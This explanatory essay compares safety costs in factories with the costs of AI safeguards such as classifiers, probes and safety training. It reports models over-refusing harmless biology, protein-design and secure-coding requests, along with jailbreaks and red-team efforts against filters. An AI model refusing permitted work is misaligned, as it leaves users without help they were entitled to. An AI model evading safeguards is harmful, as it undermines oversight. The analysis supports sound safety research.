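All employees can be included in the comparison if safety is judged by one measure at a time. The results for accident severity support the slogan. Output was rising for 99.1% of employees in industries where severity fell, compared with 88.1% where it rose. For accident frequency, the association reverses slightly. Output was rising for 97.6% of employees in industries where accidents became less frequent, compared with 98.4% where they became more frequent.

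The reversal comes mainly from industries with 332,000 employees that the committee had counted as safe even though their accident frequency was rising. One reason to rely on severity is that a crushed hand matters more than a sprained wrist, but in a small industry a few deaths or lost limbs can change the severity rate enormously. Companies making valves and fittings, with 3,358 employees, had 23% more accidents per hour and lost more than three times as many days.

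In ten industries, output, accident frequency and accident severity all rose. *Findings of the Committee* gives increases of about 20% in output per hour, 4% in accident frequency and 22% in severity for the automobile industry. In the mining of gold, silver and miscellaneous metals, output per hour rose 41% and accident frequency rose 79%.

Counting industries instead of employees also makes the pattern look weaker. According to the *Digest of the Report*, output per hour rose in 80% of the industrial groups, but accident frequency fell in only 52%.

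### What happened at individual plants

The committee had better data than its headline suggests. For 330 plants with at least four years of records, it compared the direction of output and accident frequency from one year to the next. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the percentages:

| Change from one year to the next | All 330 plants | 81 "High Level" plants |
|---|---|---|
| Output up, accidents down | 30.6% | 54.6% |
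| Output up, accidents up | 30.3% | 21.5% |
| Output down, accidents down | 22.4% | 17.5% |
| Output down, accidents up | 16.7% | 6.3% |

Across the 330 plants, accident frequency fell in 50% of the cases where output per hour rose and in 57% of the cases where output fell. This is slight evidence against the slogan.

The committee put more weight on the 81 "High Level" plants, where 60.9% of the yearly changes fitted the slogan (output rose and accidents fell, or the reverse), compared with 47.3% for all 330 plants. But a plant counted as High Level only if at least 60% of its output changes were increases and at least 60% of its accident changes were decreases. The committee had selected plants for doing well on both measures and then presented their success on both as evidence that the two were connected.

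In the High Level group, output rose in 76.1% of the comparisons and accidents fell in 72.1%. If the two were unrelated, about 61.5% of the comparisons would still have fitted the slogan (0.761 × 0.721 + 0.239 × 0.279). The actual figure was 60.9%, so these plants show no sign of a connection beyond the one built into the group's definition.

Yearly changes are not a perfect test either. When orders increase, a factory hires new people and moves experienced workers into unfamiliar jobs, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics observed that accident rates had generally risen in busy periods. A well-run plant might therefore have more accidents in a good year. This could hide a long-run connection between safety and output, but the committee's figures can't show that it did.

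### Good management as a common cause

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' summary of the study, the important relationship between safety and productivity is indirect, because both come from "a third factor," the way executives organize the industry. This could explain why some factories are both safe and productive even if safety doesn't cause productivity. *Safety and Production* adds that most companies in the largest safe and productive group were nationally known and had a reputation for progressive management.

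Staff turnover is one way this could happen. The Roots of Progress mentions a steel company where workers in their first 30 days had twelve times the accident rate of the company as a whole. New employees probably also work more slowly. A manager who persuades people to stay will probably get fewer injuries and more output without installing guards. If management explains the pattern, a badly run factory that installs guards should expect fewer injuries but not necessarily any of the good factory's extra output.

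Accidents also reduce output directly. Lewis DeBlois, a safety engineer quoted in *Safety and Production*, explained that most manufacturing is a long chain of steps, so a stoppage at one step can affect work both before and after it. Even after workers fix the problem, the plant takes time to get back to full speed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' summary estimates that insured losses were at most a quarter of the total economic loss from an accident.

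DeBlois reported that in several operations at a du Pont dye works, production rose by as much as 100% in one year while injuries fell by half. But DeBlois did not compare these operations with a similar one that had not changed its safety practices.

The longer record provides more examples of falling injury rates. The Roots of Progress reproduces these figures from Aldrich's history of workplace safety:

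| | Fall in injury rate | Injuries per million hours, first year | Injuries per million hours, last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | 96% | 43.2 (1912) | 1.9 (1937) |
| Portland cement | 96% | 97.0 (1909) | 4.3 (1939) |
| Steel | 88% | 80.8 (1907) | 9.7 (1939) |
| Paper and pulp | 67% | 46.3 (1920) | 15.2 (1939) |

A crew of 100 steelworkers, each working 3,000 hours a year, would have had about 24 injuries a year at the 1907 rate and three at the 1939 rate. This drop in injuries did not require lower output. Census figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' summary imply that between 1919 and 1923, tons of pig iron produced per dollar of wages rose 65%, and barrels of cement per dollar rose 14%.

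The decline in injuries came partly from workers changing jobs less often and working fewer hours a week. After allowing for both, Aldrich estimated that safety technology and practices lowered injury rates by 3.7% a year from 1926 to 1945, or about half over the period. More powerful machinery raised both output and danger, and safety work had to offset the added danger. Aldrich found that between 1869 and 1927, each additional horsepower per worker came with an increase of up to 3% in the injury rate.

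All these historical rates may be unreliable. DeBlois, in *Has the Industrial Accident Rate Declined Since 1913?*, concluded that federal and state statistics were too poor to answer that question. Figures from a single company or a well-organized industry are probably better than the national totals, but they come from the places that took accidents most seriously.

### Accidents and output in paper mills

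Half a century later, Ichniowski (1984) studied the question much more carefully in *Fuzzy Frontiers of Production*, using monthly records from eleven American paper mills from January 1976 to September 1982. The records showed the labor, energy and machinery used each month, so Ichniowski could test whether a mill produced less paper in months with more accidents, given the same resources.

Mills produced about 1.3% less in months with a typical accident rate than in months without accidents. At a very high accident rate, one exceeded in only a tenth of the months, they produced 2.9% less than in accident-free months. These estimates compare each mill with itself, so permanent differences in how well the mills were run can't explain them.

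A few percent of output can matter a great deal to a business with thin profits. In 1980, 1% more output at no extra cost would have raised operating income by an average of 10.9% at the nine profitable mills.

Some third factor could still have affected both accidents and output in the same month. Ichniowski tested several that mill managers and earlier research had suggested: newly hired workers, the installation of new machinery and the period after a strike. Allowing for them barely changed the result. Machine breakdowns are harder to rule out. A breakdown could slow production and also lead to injuries among the people fixing the machine, in which case the injuries would not account for all of the lost output.

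The study also explains why economists had expected the opposite result. In the standard theory, a company with a fixed budget can protect its workers only by taking money and labor away from production. Ichniowski added the output that accidents destroy. In simplified form, a mill's expected output is

$$E(Q) = Q_{\max}(s) - A(s) \times L$$

where $s$ is the share of resources the mill spends on safety, $Q_{\max}$ is its output in a month without accidents, $A$ is the expected number of accidents, and $L$ is the output lost in each one. Spending more on safety lowers $Q_{\max}$, because those resources no longer make paper. It also lowers $A$, so the mill loses less to accidents.

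Suppose a mill moves 1% of its resources into safety, which lowers its accident-free output by 1% and halves its accidents. (Ichniowski did not measure either effect.) A mill with the typical accident rate would regain about 0.65% of its output from having fewer accidents, for a net loss of about a third of a percent. A mill with the very high rate would regain about 1.5%, for a net gain of about half a percent. On these assumptions, the same spending imposes a safety tax on the first mill but raises the second mill's output, even before counting any savings on compensation.

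In the terms used earlier for AI models, the second mill was inside the Pareto frontier, so it could improve safety and output together. Ichniowski thought many firms were in this position because their managers cannot know exactly where the frontier is. Accidents give managers some of this information by revealing trouble spots that would have been expensive to find by inspecting the whole plant.

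But Ichniowski measured accidents, not safety spending, and saw no sign of major changes in that spending within the mills during the study. The results show what a mill might gain from having fewer accidents, but not what it would have to give up to reduce them.

### Random safety inspections in California

The best way to measure the cost of making workplaces safer is to change some workplaces and compare them with similar ones left unchanged. Ordinary inspection records are a poor substitute because inspectors tend to visit after a complaint or an accident, so inspected companies may look worse than others because they were already in trouble.

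California's safety regulator, however, chose some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but were not chosen. Levine (2012) told a US House of Representatives committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the others. The researchers found no reduction in sales, credit ratings, employment or wages, and no discernible harm to the firms' survival.

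This is stronger evidence than anything in the 1928 study, because firms were picked for inspection at random, so how well they were managed did not affect which ones were inspected. But it supports a different claim, that inspected firms became safer without any loss that the researchers could detect. The researchers found no evidence that these firms also became more productive.

With about 400 workplaces in each group, a small loss would have been easy to miss. If sales growth varied between firms with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points (an invented but plausible figure), the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about two points, so a 2% fall in sales would be hard to distinguish from chance. Sales also don't measure output per hour, since a firm could keep sales steady by having people work longer.

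More recent research has not necessarily helped with this part of the question. For example, *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) aims to summarize how inspections affect workers' health and safety, not output.

### The cost of safety rules

Evidence from whole industries is less favorable to the slogan. In a 1987 study, the economist Wayne Gray compared 450 US manufacturing industries and attributed about 30% of the productivity slowdown of the 1970s to safety and environmental regulation combined. Heavily regulated industries may have differed from the others in ways that also slowed them down, and the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of guards or any other single mechanism. But it is a reminder that inspecting one firm under existing rules is a much smaller change than imposing new rules on every firm.

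Part of any such slowdown comes from how economists measure productivity. If a factory installs ventilation, they count the cost of the fans as an input but don't count the workers' better health as output. A rule that saved many lives for very little money would still reduce measured productivity unless it also increased production.

These studies support the claim that companies have often reduced injuries substantially while output kept rising, and that fewer interruptions offset some of the cost of safety measures. Where accidents are frequent, the savings may exceed the cost. None of the studies shows that making a typical factory safer will make it more productive.

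The cost of a safety rule also depends on whether companies meet it by adding equipment to old machines or by replacing them. In 1978, OSHA limited cotton dust in textile mills because breathing it causes brown lung disease. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, later compared OSHA's cost forecasts for several rules with what companies had actually spent. It reported in 1995 that the cotton dust rule had cost mills less than a third of the forecast, partly because many had replaced their old machinery with faster machines that also released less dust. Some mills would have bought those machines anyway to stay competitive, so the rule doesn't account for all of the extra speed. But mills that already planned to replace their machinery could meet much of the dust limit that way, without paying for the ventilation that old machines needed, which would not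 produce any more cloth.

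## Filters placed around a finished model

A filter checks what goes into a finished model and what comes out. It is usually a classifier, a separate model that scores text for how likely it is to be harmful. If the score is above a set threshold, the system blocks the request or cuts off the answer. The main model does not change, so any answer that gets through is the one it would have given without the filter. The drawbacks are therefore the extra computing and the harmless requests and answers blocked by mistake.

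Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of the filters it built to stop people from using its Claude models to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Safety training already leads Claude to refuse such requests, but people keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get around the training. The filters mainly defend against universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. An amateur trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is much less useful.

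### Training a filter from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The researchers began with a "constitution," a list of rules in ordinary English about which kinds of content are permitted and which are forbidden. For example, Anthropic's post announcing the system, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes rules that allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model without refusal training then wrote sample questions and answers for every category. The researchers made more samples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They added harmless text from contractors and fine-tuned two classifiers on the collection.

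One classifier checks the user's input, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it, updating its score after every token (a word or part of a word). The user sees the answer appear as usual, but the system can stop it partway through.

When the team left out the training examples based on the list of permitted topics, such as school chemistry and the workings of batteries, the classifiers caught far fewer jailbreaks. This was probably because they mistook more harmless text for harmful text, so the team had to set a more lenient threshold to keep false refusals down.

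The prototype used thresholds that favored protection. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 estimated hours, but the filters refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site. An improved version refused 1.74% and blocked more of a sample of the testers' saved attacks. The prototype was therefore well inside the Pareto frontier between protection and refusals, although nobody had designed attacks specifically against the improved version.

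The published headline figures come from another version, which screens only for chemical-weapons content. That version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% increase in cost from Anthropic's prices for processing text. The average request in their sample had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 tokens of output, so input made up about 97% of the text the two classifiers processed. Most of the extra cost came from checking long documents and conversations that were almost always harmless.

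### Checking the whole exchange

The first filters checked questions and answers separately. Testers learned to exploit this, since an answer can look harmless when read without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with a single "exchange classifier" that scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Testers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but the new filter needed 50% more computing than the old pair. The team then looked for ways to avoid running it on every conversation.

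Their solution was a two-stage check. A cheap filter screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to a more expensive one, which decides whether to block them. If the cheap filter costs $c_1$ per request, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and a share $e$ of requests goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + e \times c_2$$

In an example with invented figures, a company receives a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones. Answering a request takes 100 units of computing, while checking it takes 1 unit with the first filter and 20 with the second. The first filter flags 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. The second flags 95% of harmful requests and only 0.1% of harmless ones. The first filter also flags half of the harmless requests that the second would flag.

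| Design | Extra computing | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap filter only | 1% | 50,000 | 99 |
| Expensive filter only | 20% | 1,000 | 95 |
| Cheap filter, then expensive filter | 2% | 500 | about 94 |

The two-stage design uses a tenth as much computing as running the second filter on every request, because 95% of requests never reach that filter. It also blocks fewer harmless requests, since it blocks a request only when both filters flag it. But a harmful request that the first filter misses never reaches the second. Designers therefore make the first filter very easy to trigger, which is acceptable because triggering it doesn't block the request. The reduction in computing also depends on few requests looking suspicious. If half of a customer's requests did, the extra computing would be 11%.

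In the first two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first filter used about a third as much compute per request as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The first filter therefore accounted for about 77% of the system's compute, so reducing its compute use was the obvious next step.

### Probes inside the model

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. Some patterns in these numbers are more common when the text is harmful. A linear probe is a small formula that detects such patterns:

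$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of weights learned from examples, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of harm. The model has already calculated $a$ to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

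A single odd word can produce a high score, so the team averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training. The probe still flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did. But it made different mistakes, so a probe and a classifier together caught more jailbreaks than two classifiers did.

In the final system, a probe screens everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted average of both scores. Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions:

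| System | Computing, relative to the first version | Queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then classifier and probe together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system would add roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4.0. This agrees with the table, as 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%. The percentage would be higher for a model that needs less computing, because the same classifier would still need as much as before.

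The evidence for lower costs is stronger than the evidence for better protection. The last column is based on only 13 discoveries for the first system and one for the last. If the last system were as vulnerable as the first, testers would have found nearly four vulnerabilities on average in their 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. They found no universal jailbreak of the last system, but expert testers outside the bounty program found some, with substantial effort, for the version with two classifiers in sequence.

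### Two refusal rates for the first system

Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the first system's rate in the table above is 0.073%, and the drop from that rate to 0.05% is only about a third.

The 0.38% represents 19 extra refusals that Sharma and colleagues found in 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant by their calculation. The 0.073% comes from the first week of live traffic, with a version of the old design that covered all four kinds of weapon. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that rate per query rather than per conversation. If a conversation has five queries and each has a 0.073% chance of a refusal, the chance of at least one refusal is about 0.36%, so much of the apparent improvement could come from the change of unit.

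The 0.05% figure comes from a month in which the final system ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded what it would have blocked. Comparing it with 0.073% is fairer, because both are shares of queries in live traffic. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that were refused. Some of the refused queries were presumably harmful, so the false refusal rate should be somewhat lower.

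### Who gets blocked

A filter that blocks 0.05% of requests blocks 500 in every million. A weapons filter is much more likely to block a question about toxins than one about tax returns, so a low overall rate can still be a high rate for some users. Suppose 1% of the million requests are about biology or chemistry, and all 500 blocks fall on those 10,000. The rate for these requests is then 5%, and a scientist who sends 20 of them in a day has a 64% chance of being blocked at least once.

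Sharma and colleagues measured this effect for their chemical-weapons filter. In 1,000 conversations about chemistry, it blocked 3.4% beyond those the model itself refused, about nine times the increase in refusals in general traffic. It blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder test written by experts. Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of these questions for the same level of protection, which suggests that many of the errors happen because a small classifier can't follow advanced chemistry.

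Other errors are harder to avoid because the same work can be useful or dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Security researchers, whose requests go through separate cybersecurity filters, have a similar problem because a company testing its own network uses many of the same techniques as an intruder, and the filter can't detect who authorized the work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it set a wide "safety margin," meaning the filters block requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones.

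Outside researchers have found very high false refusal rates in some fields. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) gave 19 models the same protein-design tasks and changed only the target protein. When the target was an ordinary human protein, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%, while more than half of the models refused less than 5%. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models gave the same reason, which suggests that they came from a filter rather than the model's own judgment, though the researchers could not see inside the system.

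Claude Opus 4.6 refused only 33.3% of the tasks with human proteins. Both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refused every task involving the most dangerous toxins and pathogens, so Opus 4.7's stricter behavior added no protection on this test. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 3% of the tasks with human proteins and 81.7% of the most dangerous tasks. The test used plain requests, so a model that does well on it may still be easy to jailbreak.

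In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) asked 52 models 398 biology questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer. Their tests of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in May and July 2026 come close to a before-and-after comparison of adding a filter to a finished model. In May, none of the model's refusals came from a filter on Google's servers, but by July almost all did. Its refusal rate on the dangerous questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on the harmless questions changed by no more than about two percentage points, or roughly three questions.

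Refusing more of the dangerous questions may mean refusing more of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous questions, the most of any model, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98%. The harmless questions Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused were mostly about topics close to the dangerous ones, such as virology, so the result doesn't mean it refuses a quarter of all biology questions.

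### Handing the request to a weaker model

When a filter flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system can pass it to an older Claude model that would be less help to an attacker, so the user still gets an answer. The user loses only the difference in capability between the two models. Suppose Fable 5 would solve 80% of a biologist's problems and the older model 70% (invented figures). If the filter flagged all of them, refusals would lower the biologist's success rate by 80 points, while switching to the older model would lower it by 10. An automated research job can also continue at lower quality with the older model, whereas a refusal might end it.

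Because each false alarm does less harm, a developer may tolerate many more of them. Anthropic's *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, a guide for software developers, says that the company tuned Fable 5's filters "first for robustness" and that they sometimes catch harmless technical work. Anthropic chose to launch the model with almost all biology requests blocked and sent to Claude Opus 4.8. It explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

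In August 2026, the company rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained it. Biology fallbacks dropped by about 85% in its tests, a large improvement but from a very high starting point. If the first filter had caught 90 of every 100 biology questions, the new one would still catch 13 or 14. Fable 5 can now help people with lab results and coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model (by then Claude Opus 5), and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company offers verified life scientists other Claude models with more permissive filters.

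Security researchers had similar complaints. The Context (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Matt Suiche, who works at an AI security startup, was moved to the weaker model after asking Fable 5 to "write secure code." Anthropic lists secure coding among the uses its filters are not meant to block, so this was a false alarm by the company's own standard.

Users may not know what set off the filter. Anthropic explains on a help page that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. The user sees a notice when this happens. Users can turn off automatic fallbacks, and the conversation then pauses so they can rephrase the request.

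### What a filter leaves unchanged

A filter doesn't remove knowledge from the model or change its behavior. If a harmful request gets past the filter and the model's safety training also fails, the model can answer as fully as if there were no filter. A filter also covers only the topics in its rules. One written for chemical weapons will not detect an agent that hides its mistakes or pursues a goal its user never gave it. Detecting that behavior calls for other methods, such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

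The filter also depends on the software around it. During tests of the first prototype, the classifier worked correctly, but a programming error let some users receive up to 128 more tokens after it had flagged an answer.

One company's filter does not affect other companies' models. In the tests by Marshall and colleagues, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions. Someone refused by Claude could easily try another model, though the researchers did not check whether DeepSeek's answers were accurate or would help anyone cause harm.

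DeepSeek-V3.1 is also an open-weight model, and a filter offers very little protection for such models. A company can put a filter around a model it runs on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter, even if the developer supplied one. The same is true of a probe, which uses the model's activations but is not needed to produce an answer.

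## Safety training after pretraining

Safety training changes the model's parameters, so unlike a filter, it still affects downloaded copies of the model, at least until someone fine-tunes them again. But the same parameters hold the model's knowledge and skills, so changing them can also reduce its capability. In one experiment, ten minutes of safety training left a reasoning model worse at mathematics and science than it had been before its reasoning training.

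### How safety training damages other skills

A language model uses much the same weights to process chemistry questions, poems and requests for malware. When training adjusts a weight to make refusals more likely, it also affects how the model processes every other text that depends on that weight. Researchers have found small components linked to refusal in some models, but *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that this does not show that safety as a whole is a separate part of the model.

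The wording of the safety examples can also do damage. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer pairs harmful requests with good refusals and trains the model to predict each refusal token by token. Training pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, whether or not they matter for safety. The push on the correct token's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave that token, so it is about ten times as strong at $p = 0.01$ as at $p = 0.9$.

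If another model or a person wrote the refusals, the model being trained will assign low probability to many of their words simply because the style differs from its own. Much of the training then goes into imitating that style. A reasoning model's style includes how long it thinks before answering, so a thousand examples with one-sentence thoughts may also teach it to think for only one sentence about algebra.

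### Measuring the loss

OpenAI had already seen InstructGPT lose some reading and translation ability during RLHF. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied the effect more systematically with OpenLLaMA-3B, an open-weight model with three billion parameters. The researchers trained it to follow instructions, then had it write several answers to each prompt and fine-tuned it on the answer that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose over repeated rounds, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept getting worse. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so whether training raised or lowered them overall depended on when it stopped.

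The team tried several standard remedies, including stopping early and penalizing large changes to the parameters. All of them preserved more ability but lowered the reward. Mixing in pretraining text, which had worked well for InstructGPT, was less successful than averaging the old and new weights. Even when the team used four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, that text was only about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

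Reasoning models can lose much more capability. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) began with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an ordinary Qwen model on worked examples of reasoning. That training had greatly improved its mathematics, but the model gave harmful answers to 60% of harmful questions, up from 17%. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable as ordinary ones.

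Huang and colleagues tried to restore safety by fine-tuning all the model's parameters in five passes over 1,000 examples. One dataset, DirectRefusal, paired every harmful question with the same short thought followed by a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained long chains of thought from a larger DeepSeek model.

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA (expert-level science) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | Harmful answers |
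|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |

SafeChain's ten-point drop on AIME could be due to chance, since AIME has only 30 problems and the drop amounts to three of them, but DirectRefusal's 43-point drop on MATH-500 is too large for chance to explain.

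Losing reasoning ability did not always make a model safer. When Huang and colleagues trained another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, on SafeChain, its GPQA score fell by eight points while its rate of harmful answers stayed at about 30%. A third model, which had learned from DeepSeek's reasoning, lost one point on GPQA, or two questions out of 198, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%. The team suspected that SafeChain did less damage to this model's reasoning because its style was familiar to the model.

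The experiment used a deliberately simple procedure in which every example was about a harmful question. Commercial developers usually train for several goals at once. DeepSeek, for instance, said the last stage of training for its R1 model improved helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. The 31-point average loss from DirectRefusal is therefore good evidence of how much careless safety training can reduce capability, but a poor estimate of the loss in a typical commercial model.

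### When reasoning survives but refusals increase

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, used the same two kinds of safety example on smaller Qwen3 models and found much less damage. They averaged four reasoning tests and separately measured how often each model refused harmless prompts that sound dangerous:

| Qwen3 model | Reasoning after DirectRefusal | Reasoning after SafeChain | False refusals before and after DirectRefusal |
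|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | −4.3 points | −5.1 points | 5.2% → 83.6% |
| 1.7 billion | −0.9 | −3.9 | 1.2% → 61.6% |
| 4 billion | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.8% → 32.0% |

The four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 0.2 points in reasoning after training on DirectRefusal, while s1.1-32B, which is eight times larger, lost 31. Lee and colleagues had trained Qwen3 with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of changing all the existing ones. Qwen3 had also been trained differently beforehand. Either difference could explain the gap, so the training examples alone don't determine how much reasoning ability a model loses.

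After DirectRefusal, the largest of these models refused about a third of the harmless prompts, but its mathematics scores barely fell, so those scores alone would not have revealed the problem. Some losses are even harder to notice. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which compares the losses from safety training across languages, found that refusals did not explain all of them. Some answers were worse, but evaluators noticed this only when they compared them side by side with answers from the model without safety training.

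### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total, and the other two terms are the group's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, then gives 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets half right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

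Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared pretrained models with the finished assistants made from them. These are some of the results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning:

| Model | Accuracy, pretrained → finished | Calibration error, pretrained → finished |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% → 39.8% | 0.02 → 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% → 47.8% | 0.04 → 0.48 |
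| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% → 43.1% | 0.06 → 0.45 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the models became far too confident in their answers. On GPQA, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%. This would be a serious problem for software that sends a model's least confident answers to a person for checking, because wrong answers would no longer stand out.

The comparison covers all of post-training, including the parts that teach a model to chat and follow instructions. Hu and colleagues did not isolate the effect of safety training, and post-training without it might produce much of the same overconfidence.

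### Projecting the safety update

One remedy is to allow only those changes that leave the model's work on other tasks alone. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, did this layer by layer. A layer multiplies incoming activations by a matrix of weights, $W$. The researchers ran 1,000 ordinary questions about common sense, mathematics and code through the model and recorded the incoming activations as the columns of a matrix $K$. The layer's output for those questions is $WK$. If safety training adds $\Delta$ to the weights, the output stays the same whenever

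$$\Delta K = 0, \quad \text{because} \quad (W + \Delta)K = WK + \Delta K = WK$$

The updates that satisfy this condition make up the null space. To stay inside it, Niu and colleagues calculated the eigenvectors of $KK^T$, which are directions in the space of activations. Each has an eigenvalue showing how heavily the ordinary questions use that direction. The researchers kept the directions with eigenvalues below 0.0005, put them in the columns of a matrix $\hat{U}$, and replaced each safety gradient $G$ with

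$$G_{\text{projected}} = G\,\hat{U}\hat{U}^T$$

For example, a neuron might have two inputs with weights (2, 1). Ordinary questions always produce the inputs (3, 4), so the neuron's output is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. Harmful requests produce (5, 0), and a higher output on them makes a refusal more likely. The most direct update adds (1, 0) to the weights. This raises the output on harmful requests from 10 to 15, but it also raises the output on ordinary questions from 10 to 13.

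The direction (0.8, −0.6) is at a right angle to (3, 4), and the part of the update that lies along it is (0.64, −0.48). This projected update doesn't change the output on ordinary questions, because 0.64 × 3 − 0.48 × 4 = 0. It raises the output on harmful requests by 3.2, which is 64% of the original effect, and a larger step could make up the difference.

The protection covers only the tasks in the sample. Suppose poems produce the inputs (4, 3) and the sample contains no poems. The projected update then changes the neuron's output on poems from 11 to 12.12. Adding poems to the sample would prevent this change, but it would also prevent any update at all, because no direction in two dimensions is at a right angle to both (3, 4) and (4, 3). A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so the conflict is milder. Niu and colleagues found that increasing the sample from 500 questions to 2,000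 preserved more ability but made the models less safe.

With the usual sample of 1,000, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while its score on the MATH test went from 74.8% to 75.1%. An older method, SafeRLHF, lowered the MATH score to 44.6%. With projection, the largest drop in any general score was about three points, for Llama3-8B on an instruction-following test. Projection made each training step 4–9% slower than training with no protection. But both models had already been through their developers' safety training, so the experiment measured how much capability they lost when more was added. None of the seven general tests was designed to detect false refusals.

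Sun and colleagues used projection differently, to protect a score on reasoning problems rather than a layer's activations. Let $g_s$ be the direction of the safety update and $g_r$ the direction that improves reasoning fastest. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, the method replaces the safety update with

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{g_s \cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

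If $g_r$ is (1, 0) and $g_s$ is (−3, 4), the corrected update is (0, 4).

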